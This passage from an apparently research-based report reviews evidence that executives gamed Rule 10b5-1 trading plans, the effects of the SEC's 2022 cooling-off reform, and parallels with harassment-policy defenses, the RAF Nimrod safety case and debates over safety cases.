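The Wall Street Journal published a similar analysis in June 2022, which Cooley PubCo (2022) summarizes. It examined 75,000 planned sales from 2016 through 2021 and adjusted the returns for movements in each company's sector. About 20% of the sales took place within 60 trading days of the plan's adoption, and prices fell after these sales more often than after later ones. Insiders made $500 million more from these early sales than they would have by selling three months later. When insiders waited 120 days or more, prices were about equally likely to fall or rise after the sale, as expected by chance.

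The extra $500 million comes to about $33,000 a sale. That is a little under 2% of the average sale of $1.9 million in Larcker and colleagues' data, so the two analyses agree fairly well on the size of the effect. But they are not independent, since both used Form 144 filings from mostly the same years.

The Journal also described a company where insiders made 21 sales on the day they adopted their plans, and the price dropped within 60 days after 17 of them. If each sale had an even chance of coming before a drop, there would be about a 0.4% chance that 17 or more did. But reporters look for striking examples, and several insiders may have sold before the same drop, so the averages are more informative. Fortune's *How to really stop some insider trading* (2012) had criticized the newspaper's earlier study of executives' trades on similar grounds, calling its design "the data equivalent of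 entrapment".

### Did plans restrain chief executives?

Planned sales could be suspiciously profitable and still rely less on inside information than the sales executives would otherwise have made. In *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?*, Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) compared planned and unplanned sales. They studied 13,930 sales by 1,629 chief executives from 2013 to 2020, 8,554 of them under plans, and measured abnormal returns over the 40 trading days after each sale.

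Shares fell by an average of 1.02% after planned sales and 2.28% after other sales. So planned sales were less suspicious, but the fall after them was still statistically significant. This contradicts Mavruk and Seyhun, who found no difference between the two groups. One possible reason is that insiders did not have to label planned trades on the main reporting form during the period of either study. If many of the "unplanned" sales in the earlier study were planned, the two groups would have looked more alike than they were. Fich and colleagues checked their own result on restricted shares, for which sellers had to disclose a plan, and found nearly the same difference.

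The difference between planned and unplanned sales nearly disappeared when chief executives had a lot at stake. Fich and colleagues picked out the quarter of sales that were largest relative to the executive's total wealth in the company's shares and options. Shares fell by 2.94% after the planned sales in this group and by 2.92% after the unplanned ones. Large planned sales also came before disappointing earnings 56% of the time, compared with 49% for other planned sales.

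The rule seems to restrain executives when they have little to gain from breaking it. Individual gains were modest, though. Fich and colleagues estimate that executives making these large planned sales avoided an extra loss of about $39,000 on average, less than 1% of a typical chief executive's annual pay in their sample. That average can hide a few very profitable trades among many ordinary ones.

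Henry, Plesko and Rawson (2024) also found evidence in favor of the plans. During the COVID-19 pandemic, insiders' sales were profitable only when made outside plans. The pandemic was a favorable test in one respect, because an executive who signed a plan in 2019 could not have known it was coming. It also changed companies' prospects quickly, which gave insiders without plans an unusually large advantage over other investors.

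None of this proves that plans made executives more honest, because executives chose whether to use them. Those with nothing to hide may have preferred plans. Fich and colleagues compared planned sales with unplanned ones by similar executives at similar companies and still found a difference, but they could not match executives by their intentions.

### Canceled sales and well-timed news

The evidence that insiders profited by canceling plans is more indirect. Jagolinzer found that insiders tended to end plans early before their companies' shares did well, as we would expect if they knew good news was coming. But the study relied on voluntary disclosure, and companies rarely disclosed cancellations.

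Fich and colleagues therefore looked for gaps in regular selling. They counted April as a missing sale if, for example, a chief executive sold in every other month from January to July. They found 85 gaps. The stock's abnormal return averaged −1.32% in the 20 trading days before the missing sale and +1.61% in the 20 days after it. Executives who canceled sales because the price was about to recover would produce this pattern.

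A price limit could produce it too. If the price falls below the limit in April, the plan skips that month, and it sells again in May only if the price has recovered. Fich and colleagues selected gaps that were followed by the executive's usual sales, so they would have tended to pick cases where the price went back up. They acknowledge that the missing sales could reflect either cancellations or price limits. But they treat both as ways for executives to benefit from inside information, even though an executive can set an ordinary limit without having any.

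There is also some evidence that companies timed news to help executives. Mitts (2020), in *Insider Trading and Strategic Disclosure*, found that companies were unusually likely to release good news on days when executives sold under plans. Price limits again offer an innocent explanation, since good news raises the price and can trigger a sale. But Mitts also found that prices later fell back, and fell further when executives had sold more shares, which is harder to explain with price limits alone. This suggests that some of the good news had made the shares look more valuable than they were, although heavy selling can also follow an unusually large price jump that would have faded anyway.

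### How common was the gaming?

Larcker and colleagues acknowledge that returns cannot show that a particular trade was illegal. An executive might sell because the price seems too high, without knowing any specific fact the law would count as inside information.

The averages still give a rough estimate of how many plans were informed. Suppose informed executives avoided a 20% fall on average, and everyone else's shares performed in line with their industry. An average fall of 2.5% among plans that started within 30 days would then mean that about one in eight of them was informed. For plans that started after 31 to 60 days, it would be about one in thirteen. These two groups made up 14% and 25% of all plans, so about 4% of all plans would have been informed. If informed executives avoided only a 10% fall, the figure would be about 7%.

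These are illustrations, and they leave out executives who canceled plans, timed announcements or used information that took longer to come out. But they show that cheating in a few percent of plans would be enough to explain the returns.

The main reason to believe that some executives gamed the defense is that returns were worst when they sold soon after adopting a plan. Investors' reactions to insider sales cannot easily explain this, because investors usually didn't know the adoption date and so had little reason to react more strongly to a quick sale. Executives may instead have hurried to sell because they correctly thought the price was temporarily high. That probably explains some of the effect, but it doesn't explain very well why the price falls were concentrated among sales made before the next earnings announcement.

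A better test would examine what happened when the SEC's 2022 amendments stopped insiders from trading quickly, rather than compare insiders who chose different delays. *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform* (Honigsberg and Jackson, 2026) discusses the results of this kind of test. Even without that test, there is good evidence that a minority of executives exploited the lack of a waiting period, especially just before earnings announcements. The evidence that executives gained from single-trade plans and from canceling sales is weaker, because ordinary price limits could produce much of the same pattern.

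## What happened when the rule was tightened and enforced?

On December 14, 2022, the SEC tightened the conditions for the trading-plan defense. The most important change was a cooling-off period, a required wait between adopting a plan and making the first trade under it.

Companies and lawyers argued over how long the wait should be. In June 2021 Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, spoke of four to six months, and the SEC formally proposed 120 days that December. *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) collects the main objections. The National Association of Manufacturers pointed out that the rule already barred insiders from adopting a plan while they held inside information. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thought critics wrongly assumed that executives routinely try to commit fraud. The American Bar Association warned that a long wait would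 push people with sudden cash needs to sell outside plans. The SEC settled on 90 days, with a longer wait in some cases.

### The new conditions

For directors and officers, the cooling-off period ends on the later of two dates, but never more than 120 days after they adopt the plan:

- 90 days after adoption
- two business days after the company files its quarterly or annual report for the quarter in which they adopted the plan

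Under the old rule, an executive could sign a plan on March 20 and sell on April 10, before the company announced its quarterly results on April 25. Now sales under that plan cannot start until June 18, well after the results are public. The second date matters more for plans adopted early in a quarter. If the executive signs on January 20 and the company files its report on May 4, the wait is 106 days, until May 6.

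The 120-day limit leaves a small gap. Annual reports come out later than quarterly ones, so an executive who signs on October 5 might have to wait until late February for the report on that quarter, but the limit ends the wait on February 2. Many companies announce their annual results before they file the full report, which makes the gap smaller.

Changing the amount, price or timing of trades counts as adopting a new plan, which starts a new waiting period. The SEC still lets insiders cancel a plan, but those who want another now have to wait again.

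The SEC also generally limited insiders to one plan at a time for open-market trades. Previously, an executive could put each quarter's sale in a separate plan and cancel only the sales that looked unwise. An insider can still sign a second plan that starts after the first one ends. If the insider cancels the first plan early, the cooling-off period for the second starts on the cancellation date.

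Plans with a single trade qualify for the defense only once every 12 months. An executive could get around the wording of this limit by writing a plan with two sales a week apart, though a court might treat that as evasion.

Directors and officers must also certify in the plan that they have no inside information and are acting in good faith. The defense already required both, so the certification mainly makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later. The certification is a condition of the defense, but nobody has to file it publicly, according to PRIA, a site that summarizes federal notices.

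The good-faith condition now applies to the insider's conduct throughout the plan, so it also covers a chief executive who delays bad news until a planned sale has gone through. An investigator still has to notice the delay and find out why it happened.

Finally, the SEC required more disclosure. Companies must reveal in their quarterly and annual reports when directors and officers adopted or ended plans. Insiders must tick a box on Form 4 if they traded under a plan, and give the plan's adoption date. Companies must also publish their insider trading policies or explain why they have none, as Crowell & Moring's *SEC Issues Tougher Insider Trading Rules for Executives* notes.

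The SEC exempted some people and trades from some of the tighter requirements. Employees who are not directors or officers wait only 30 days and do not have to certify anything. Insiders could keep using plans they had adopted before February 27, 2023, without a new wait. Companies trading their own shares, usually to buy them back, have no cooling-off period and no limits on overlapping or single-trade plans, although they must act in good faith. Yet companies, like their executives, can have inside information. In 2020 the SEC settled a case accusing Andeavor, an oil refiner, of buying back shares while aware of inside information.

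### Insiders stopped trading quickly

Kim and colleagues studied 174,634 sales by directors and officers from 2021 through 2024, and treated those from April 2023 onward as post-reform. Among planned sales with a known adoption date, the share made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%. It had stayed near 30% until the amendments took effect and then dropped almost at once. Most of the quick sales moved to between 90 and 120 days after adoption.

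The starting figure is uncertain because, before the reform, insiders did not have to give the adoption date on Form 4 and did so for only about half of planned sales. Insiders who sold soon after adopting a plan had little reason to disclose the date, so the actual fall was probably even larger. Larcker and colleagues found a much higher starting figure, 58%, using dates from Form 144.

A few of the remaining quick sales came from plans that predated the reform. Kim and colleagues also found several hundred quick sales under newer plans that broke the rule and so had no protection. On average, share prices did not fall significantly after these sales, which suggests that the sellers were careless rather than well informed.

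Planned sales fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.3% of all insider sales, so insiders did not abandon plans in large numbers. The true decline was probably somewhat larger, because some insiders did not label planned sales before the SEC added a box for them to Form 4.

### Whether planned sales became less profitable is less clear

The reform's longer wait was meant to stop insiders from trading on inside information. Kim and colleagues tested whether it did by looking at abnormal returns after planned sales. If executives can no longer sell ahead of bad news, share prices should fall less after they sell.

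Abnormal returns after planned sales rose by 1.9 percentage points over 30 days and 6.3 points over 180 days. Planned sales also became 3.4 points less likely to come before the company reported earnings below analysts' forecasts. Abnormal returns after unplanned sales rose less, by 0.8 points over 30 days and 2.2 points over 180 days.

Share prices fell sharply for much of 2022 and rose strongly after the reform, and the adjustment for the market may not remove all of that difference from these comparisons. So Kim and colleagues also measured how much planned sales changed relative to unplanned ones, which were made in the same market conditions. They repeated this with different periods before the reform.

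| Period before the reform | Change in abnormal return over 30 days | Change over 180 days | Change in chance of preceding an earnings miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to March 2023 | +1.2 points | +3.9 points | −5.4 points |
| Same period, without the 2022 bear market | +1.5 points | +5.3 points | −5.5 points |
| January 2006 to March 2023 | +0.6 points | +0.6 points | −0.6 points |

The first two rows are evidence that the reform worked. In the last row, the effect nearly disappears, and only the 30-day change is even weakly significant. Over the longer period, prices had done better after planned sales than after unplanned ones, but in 2021 and 2022 they did worse. Some of the improvement after the reform may therefore be a return to normal after two unusual years.

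Kim and colleagues have reasons to prefer the shorter period. It leaves out 2020, when the pandemic began, and avoids mixing enforcement under the Biden administration with enforcement under the first Trump administration, which pursued fewer insider trading cases. Still, the result is fragile because it depends so much on the starting year.

The improvement over 180 days is also too large to come from the waiting period alone. The share of planned sales that were quick fell by about 29 percentage points. For that change to raise the average return by 3.9 points, prices would have had to fall about 13 points more after quick sales than after slow ones. In the data from Larcker and colleagues, the gap was closer to 3 points, which would raise the average by a little under 1 point.

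Another of the study's results casts doubt on the cooling-off period as the cause. Abnormal returns over 180 days rose by 6.1 points for executives who had sold within 90 days of adoption at least once before the reform. They rose by 10.6 points for executives who had not, even though the new wait required much less change from them. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but if the cooling-off period were driving the results, the first group should have had the larger rise. Other parts of the reform, such as the certification, might have made the second group more careful, but market conditions seem at least as likely an explanation.

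Other results favor a real effect. At companies where quick sales had been common, the improvement over 30 days was 2.3 points relative to unplanned sales, compared with 0.7 points at other companies. The first group also had the bigger drop in sales before disappointing earnings. On the day of a planned sale, before investors knew that an insider was selling, trading moved the price less than it had before the reform. We would expect this if the sales reflected less inside information, and a change in investors' opinion of trading plans cannot easily explain it.

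### A second study found no decline

In *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025) linked 158,000 sales by executives to the dates when the executives adopted their plans. Before the reform, executives earned substantial abnormal returns from what the paper calls "loophole trades", including single-trade plans and sales soon after adoption. The reform ended those trades, but executives' abnormal returns did not decline.

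They suggest two explanations. Some executives or companies may have restrained themselves before the reform, leaving less for it to stop. Afterward, executives may have moved their opportunistic trades to the edge of what the rule allowed.

The evidence from Kim and colleagues fits the second explanation better. Among insiders who disclosed their adoption dates, quick sales remained common until the amendments took effect, so there was little sign of earlier restraint. But planned sales did cluster just after the 90-day mark. Many of those executives probably had ordinary reasons for selling as soon as they were allowed to. Others may have had information that would take four months or more to come out. A 90-day wait doesn't stop an executive who knows in March that a drug trial is going badly from selling before the company publishes the results in September.

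Both studies found that insiders obeyed the waiting period, but they differ on whether it cost insiders anything. The choice of years may explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues had adoption dates for about 54,000 sales between 2021 and 2024, and their results shrink when they go back to 2006. The other study's 158,000 dated sales probably cover a longer period or also draw on other filings.

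The effect may also be hard to detect in averages. The rough calculation above suggests that the wait improves the average return by about 1 point, but the 180-day returns in Kim and colleagues' data have a standard deviation of 34 points, and the margin of error on their 3.9-point estimate is about 3 points either way. A study could easily find no decline in executives' profits even if the reform had stopped the worst trades, or find a large decline that mostly reflects the market. Most likely, the waiting period reduced trading on short-lived secrets, by an amount nobody has measured well, and had little effect on other trades.

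### Trading outside plans

The SEC had worried that strict conditions would drive insiders out of plans. It acknowledged that the reform might achieve little if those insiders then traded on inside information outside the plans.

To look for this, Kim and colleagues followed "potential abusers", the executives who had previously sold within 90 days of adopting a plan. The planned share of these executives' sales fell by 8.6 percentage points more than it did for other executives, while their number of unplanned sales stayed about the same. So for the most part, they gave up some planned sales without replacing them with unplanned ones.

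The potential abusers may have kept exploiting inside information in the unplanned sales they did make. After the reform, 30-day abnormal returns following other executives' unplanned sales improved by 1.9 points, but returns following the potential abusers' unplanned sales did not improve. Kim and colleagues conclude that this group went on trading opportunistically outside plans. The evidence is thin, because the difference appears over 30 days but not over 180, and not in sales before poor earnings. The label "potential abuser" is also broad, covering the people behind 69% of the sales in this part of the study, many of whom had surely done nothing wrong.

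*Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* (Ye, Zeng and Zhang, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) examines companies whose insiders stopped using plans after the reform. Those insiders' planned sales had predicted price falls, which would not be expected if the companies had left only because of the extra cost and delay. Companies that started using plans after the reform showed no such pattern, and the total number of plans rose. This suggests that the new conditions deterred dishonest users more than honest ones, contrary to what the American Bar Association had feared.

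### Gifts and cancellations

The SEC addressed two other abuses with different disclosure deadlines. It required insiders to report gifts of shares promptly, but let companies wait until their next quarterly or annual report to disclose canceled plans.

An executive who gives shares to charity can usually deduct their market value on the day of the gift. Until 2023, insiders could report gifts on Form 5, which is due 45 days after the end of the company's financial year. Suppose a company's share price is $60 on November 10 and $50 on December 20, when an executive donates 100,000 shares. By claiming to have made the gift on November 10, the executive can deduct $6 million instead of $5 million. Earlier researchers had suspected such backdating because the dates of large gifts tended to fall at price peaks.

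Insiders must now report gifts on Form 4 within two business days, which makes it much harder to look back and choose a date. The average reporting delay fell from 55 days to 5. Before the reform, prices rose until the reported date of gifts worth more than $1 million and then fell, but the fall disappeared after the reform. Abnormal returns over the 180 days after the reported date rose by 6.5 points for gifts above $1 million and by 15.4 points for gifts above $10 million. The total value of gifts did not drop, so executives apparently kept giving without the extra tax benefit.

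The evidence on gifts has weaknesses. Only 192 gifts above $10 million were made after the reform, and the market change that complicates the results on sales could also affect the results on gifts. When Kim and colleagues included smaller gifts, 30-day returns got slightly worse. But backdating is worth the most on large gifts, which is where the pattern changed. The reform may also have had a side effect. *Insider Reporting of Gifts* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Penn State in which companies whose insiders had tended to make gifts on high-price days cut research spending after the reform.

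Cancellations look worse. Kim and colleagues found 311 sales plans that insiders ended early between June 2023 and June 2025, excluding cases where the insider had left the company or adopted a replacement plan. On average, the canceled plans had 246 days left. Share prices had usually been rising before the cancellation and kept rising afterward, with an average abnormal return of 4.5% over the next 60 days and 10.7% over the next 180. Investors learned of the cancellation an average of 82 days later.

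We would expect this pattern if executives cancelled sales because they knew good news was coming. An executive without inside information could also cancel because the shares were doing well and seemed likely to keep rising, but such guesses should not be so profitable on average. Wilson Sonsini suggested that some executives cancel very profitable sales to avoid looking as if they had cheated. That may explain some cases, but holding the shares for a still higher price could also look suspicious.

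Nobody has comparable data from before the reform, so cancellations may have become less common or less profitable. Several commenters told the SEC that immediate disclosure could tip off the market, for example when executives cancel their plans because of secret merger talks, and that professional investors would profit first. That risk is real, but it exists because cancellations carry information, which other investors lack when they trade during the 82 days.

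Besides speed, the two rules differ in what prompt disclosure can prevent. Requiring insiders to report gifts within two days makes it almost impossible to backdate them by a month. Prompt disclosure of a cancellation would only make the executive easier to catch, and canceling while aware of inside information still does not violate Rule 10b-5. Kim and colleagues suggest that faster disclosure might deter such cancellations anyway.

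The SEC also required companies to list separately any stock options they grant close to important announcements. This information was already public, yet the share of grants made close to earnings news fell from 13.1% to 9.3%. There was no sign that executives had been profiting from the timing of these grants before the reform. Companies seem to have moved the grants to avoid attention.

### Did share prices become less accurate?

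Some economists defend insider trading by arguing that it moves prices toward what a company is worth. If they are right, stopping it could leave investors with less accurate prices.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a measure called the variance ratio. If price movements are unpredictable, their variance over 15 seconds should be three times their variance over 5 seconds. A departure from this ratio means recent movements help predict the next ones, so the market is not absorbing information immediately. After the reform, the departure grew slightly more at companies where quick sales had been common than at others. The difference was about 0.01, on a scale where zero means no departure.

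Ye, Zeng and Zhang compared companies that used trading plans with companies that did not, and found no loss of accuracy on any of five other measures. They think outside investors may have made up for the missing insider sales by doing more research. They report that people looked up more of the affected companies' filings after the reform.

There seems to be little downside here. The variance ratio mostly measures how smoothly trading works from one moment to the next, whereas the argument for insider trading is about news that would otherwise stay hidden for weeks.

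### Company policies and the Peizer case

Companies, as well as the SEC, influenced executives in these years. More than 90% of public companies have their own insider trading policies, which often go further than the law. Many require a company lawyer to approve any trading plan. Honigsberg and Jackson argue that companies were tightening these policies at the same time, and that this may explain part of what Kim and colleagues attribute to the rule.

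Law firms steadily advised companies to take more care in the two years before the final rule. In late 2020, after the Andeavor settlement, Simpson Thacher told companies to check more carefully for inside information before buying back shares. When the SEC proposed its amendments in December 2021, other firms immediately recommended reviewing trading plans. In November 2022, a month before the final rule, Morrison & Foerster urged companies to adopt cooling-off periods without waiting for a requirement.

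Some of this advice followed the SEC's case against Matthew Panuwat, an employee of the drug company Medivation. The SEC alleged that Panuwat learned another company was about to acquire Medivation, then bought shares in a similar company that were likely to rise on the news. Medivation's policy forbade employees from using its confidential information this way, and the judge relied partly on that policy in letting the case go ahead. A company's internal rules could therefore help create legal duties for its employees.

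Honigsberg and Jackson point out that the reform had the strongest effects at companies with weak controls. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that these companies had the most abuse for the rule to stop. But these companies also had the most room to improve their own policies, which could also explain the stronger effects. Both explanations can be true, since some companies probably improved their policies because of the rule.

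The rule explains the longer waits before selling better than company policies do. Quick sales collapsed when the rule took effect, and executives began selling just after 90 days. If the cause had been companies revising their policies over several years, quick sales would have declined gradually, starting before 2023. Company policies more plausibly explain subtler changes, such as fewer sales before disappointing earnings.

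Fear of prosecution is a third possibility. On March 1, 2023, two days after the cooling-off period took effect, the authorities announced charges against Terren Peizer, the chief executive of the health-care company Ontrak. Brattle, an economic consultancy, describes the case as the first criminal one based entirely on misuse of trading plans.

Peizer adopted two plans in 2021 knowing that Ontrak might lose its largest customer. According to prosecutors, two brokers warned him about trading without a cooling-off period, and he refused to wait. He started selling within days. When Ontrak announced in August that the customer was leaving, its share price fell by more than 44%. Prosecutors calculated that he avoided over $12.5 million in losses.

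Peizer defended himself by pointing to Ontrak's internal approval of the plans. But the trading-plan defense depends on what the insider knew when adopting the plan, and a company's approval cannot change that. A jury convicted him of securities fraud and insider trading in June 2024. A judge later sentenced him to 42 months in prison, and he appealed. After the verdict, the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner advised companies to review how they approve plans to make sure the executives adopting them have no inside information.

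The case shows that prosecutors could defeat a dishonest plan under the original rule if they had enough evidence. They had to prove what Peizer knew and when, and the verdict came almost three years after his last sale. Under the amended rule, he could not have sold under his August plan until November, long after the bad news was out, so nobody would have needed to prove what he knew.

Civil courts had also begun to examine quick trades more closely. In shareholder lawsuits, judges had usually treated sales under a plan as innocent, even when the executive sold soon after adopting it. But judges were not persuaded by this defense in a 2015 case against the former head of Keurig Green Mountain and a 2022 case against the software company Pluralsight, because the sales were unusually large or came too soon. Few courts have yet ruled on plans adopted under the new conditions.

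### What semiannual reporting would do to the waiting period

The cooling-off period depends on how often companies publish their results, and that may change. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months on a new form instead of filing quarterly reports (*Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). The plan was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticized it for overstating the benefits and understating the harms.

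The SEC would adjust Rule 10b5-1 to match. SRFC, a law firm, expects longer waits for directors and officers who adopt plans in the first or third quarter, because the next report would come later. More of those waits would reach the 120-day maximum.

Half-yearly reporting would lengthen the wait before a plan could sell, but the maximum on that wait could let the plan sell before investors learned the results. Suppose an executive signs a plan on March 20, knowing that the first quarter has gone badly. Under quarterly reporting, investors learn the results in April, and the plan cannot sell until June 18. If the company instead published nothing until its half-year report on August 10, the wait would reach its maximum on July 18, and the plan could sell more than three weeks before investors found out. The executive would still have no valid defense, having known the results when signing,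 but someone would again have to prove that knowledge.

Companies would probably also disclose cancellations later if they could wait for a half-year report. They now disclose them in quarterly reports, after an average of 82 days, and that delay might roughly double.

How much this matters depends on whether companies keep announcing quarterly earnings voluntarily. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Insider Trading Anxiety Muddles SEC’s Semiannual Reporting Push* (2026) expect many to do so, which would make most of the important information public before executives could trade. The SEC expects only about 20% of companies to switch to semiannual reporting, partly because of worries about insider trading. The greatest risk would come from companies that stop publishing quarterly results but still compile them for their executives and boards.

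## Have other procedure-based protections failed in the same way?

Researchers who study trading plans have an unusual advantage because share prices eventually give some indication of what insiders knew. Outsiders have much less information when a company claims credit for a harassment policy or an engineering document. Evidence from employment law, military aviation and pollution control helps show whether the problems with trading plans were specific to the stock market.

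### Harassment policies as a defense

In June 1998 the US Supreme Court decided two cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, about when an employer is liable for sexual harassment by a supervisor. The employer can raise an affirmative defense unless the supervisor took official action against the employee, such as firing or demoting her. It must prove both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure or to avoid the harm in some other way.

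Having a written policy does not automatically satisfy the first part. Boca Raton had one, but the city never gave it to the lifeguards at the beach where Beth Ann Faragher worked, and the Court ruled that the city could not use the defense. Because the defense includes a quality standard, it should be harder to game than a rule that requires only a document.

The standard helps only if judges apply it, and Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that they often do not. Discrimination law is vague about what employers must do, so personnel managers and company lawyers fill the gap with policies, grievance procedures and training. Once most large employers have these measures, lawyers cite them in court as signs of good conduct, and judges come to see them that way too. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organizations a law is supposed to regulate end up determining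 what it requires.

Edelman and colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, in which a judge infers that an employer did not discriminate from the mere presence of a procedure. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little clout, and when the legal theory required the judge to rule on something about the employer that nobody could observe directly.

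*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analyzed a representative sample of judicial opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge showed this deference, relying uncritically on the existence of their procedures. The pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, so hostility to discrimination claims does not easily explain it.

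Some of that difference may be deserved, since employers with complaint procedures may treat people better. The samples also leave out disputes that settled before a judge wrote an opinion. They include discrimination of every kind, and because they end in 1999, they mostly cover the years before the Supreme Court created the harassment defense in 1998. They are good evidence that judges accepted procedures without examining them, but weaker evidence of how courts have applied the defense since.

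The second part of the defense creates a different problem, because most people who are harassed do not complain. A task force of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, reported in 2016 that roughly three in four never told a supervisor, manager or union representative. Many feared disbelief or retaliation, and courts have often held that a general fear of retaliation does not excuse an employee's silence. An intimidating complaint procedure may therefore reduce complaints, and each missing complaint helps the employer prove the second part. Only a judge who looks closely at the procedure under the first part can prevent this.

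There is some evidence that the procedures themselves work badly. *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), by Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev, followed 805 companies over 32 years. Dobbin and Kalev reasoned that women often leave after being harassed, so the number of women managers should rise after a program that reduces harassment. The number fell after companies introduced grievance procedures and after they introduced training for ordinary employees, but rose after they trained managers to notice trouble and step in. The measure is indirect, and companies may have introduced procedures when they already had a problem. But if the results are roughly right, courts were giving employers credit for some programs that did not help.

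The law professor Kimberly Krawiec made a broader version of this argument in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). US law rewards internal compliance programs in several fields, for instance by reducing fines for convicted companies whose programs were effective. Krawiec argued that courts and regulators cannot easily tell an effective program from a cheap imitation, so a company that cares mainly about liability will choose the imitation. The reduced penalties then deter too little misconduct, and society also pays for a great deal of useless compliance work.

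Krawiec's argument holds only if imitating compliance costs less than real compliance and courts cannot detect the imitation. Neither condition holds everywhere. In *Faragher*, it was easy to see that the policy had never reached employees at the beach. An employer that distributes its policy, trains everyone and then quietly protects its best salesman is much harder to catch, because the evidence lies in how it handles individual complaints.

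### How the Nimrod safety case went wrong

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before.

The Ministry of Defence made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft in September 2002. The Nimrod was then more than 30 years old, so its safety case came too late to shape the original design, but it could still reveal dangers that earlier engineers had missed. Manufacturers had fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, added a further hot-air system in about 1979, and made the refueling equipment permanent in about 1989. Together, these changes created such a danger by putting fuel close to a source of ignition.

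The ministry gave most of the work to BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had made those changes. The job took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. A ministry team was to check and finish the work, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The procedure therefore had an author, a customer and an outside reviewer, as a careful regulator might want.

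The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which the government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Haddon-Cave's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures by all three organizations:

- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that covered the hot pipe. At meetings in 2004 to hand over the work, it deliberately did not tell its customer how many it had left.
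- The ministry's team put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully and approved them. It later rated the fire risk from the pipe as "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

The document also contained factual errors. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which now guides writers of such documents, lists several. The safety case recorded a system for detecting and putting out fires around the pipe, but none existed. Its writers thought the pipe was hot only while the engines were starting, although crews used it throughout a flight. They put the chance of a fuel coupling leak at one in a million flying hours, but service records showed about 30 such leaks in 1988, and by 2006 there was one a fortnight on operational aircraft.

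Air and ground crews could probably have corrected some of this in an afternoon. But nobody involved them, and few people at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed. It was fully accessible only through one computer terminal at a BAE site.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. Although such judgments are easier to make after an accident, the reviewers did not need hindsight here, because BAE had already listed the hazard and anyone who read the reports could have seen that it was unresolved.

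The main cause was complacency rather than fraud. Everyone assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork about what they thought they knew. BAE came closest to gaming the process at the handover, when it got its work approved by hiding how much was missing. Haddon-Cave also found that the ministry's effort to cut costs by 20% in five years had pushed safety down its list of priorities.

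The Nimrod safety case was not a process-based safe harbor, because completing it gave nobody immunity. Such documents did have some legal value. The Ministry of Defence advises its staff that written safety justifications carry more weight at common law than verbal testimony, and that a written system is essential for meeting legal obligations. But the Nimrod case became an empty exercise even though the people writing it had little legal protection to gain. Immunity would have given them another reason to finish the document, but no reason to examine the pipe more closely unless somebody was going to judge the contents.

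### Do safety cases invite people to look for good news?

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has investigated several major accidents, thinks the problem goes beyond one badly run project. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is safe. People arguing for a conclusion tend to notice evidence that supports it and overlook the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson also objects that companies write safety cases after the design is finished, when problems are expensive to fix, and that writing them can take effort away from safety work. In remarks published as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments and do little to make the system safe.

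Leveson (2014) would rather require specific safety work, and argued in a mailing-list discussion headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* that confirmation bias does not arise when people simply have to follow a process, because they do not choose what to show the regulator. One of Leveson's favorite examples is SUBSAFE, a program of strict requirements that the US Navy introduced after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. The navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

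But people can game required steps too, as insiders did with trading plans. Such steps also suit some industries better than others. In a review of *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Peter Wilkinson, a former British offshore safety regulator, replies to Leveson that the navy's submarines are fairly uniform, with only a few classes. He says offshore oil platforms differ too much in design, and change too quickly, for any rulebook to keep up. AI systems are probably more like the platforms.

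Wilkinson largely agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias but thinks a strong regulator is the solution. British and Australian offshore rules depend on officials who challenge each safety case, and Wilkinson believes these officials have had higher status and better pay than their American counterparts. He regards the Nimrod safety case as too seriously flawed to be a fair test of the method.

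Other defenders concede more. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, reject the claim that companies write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They also call the evidence for the method's value poor, though all three work at the University of York, which did much to develop it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, citing research that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

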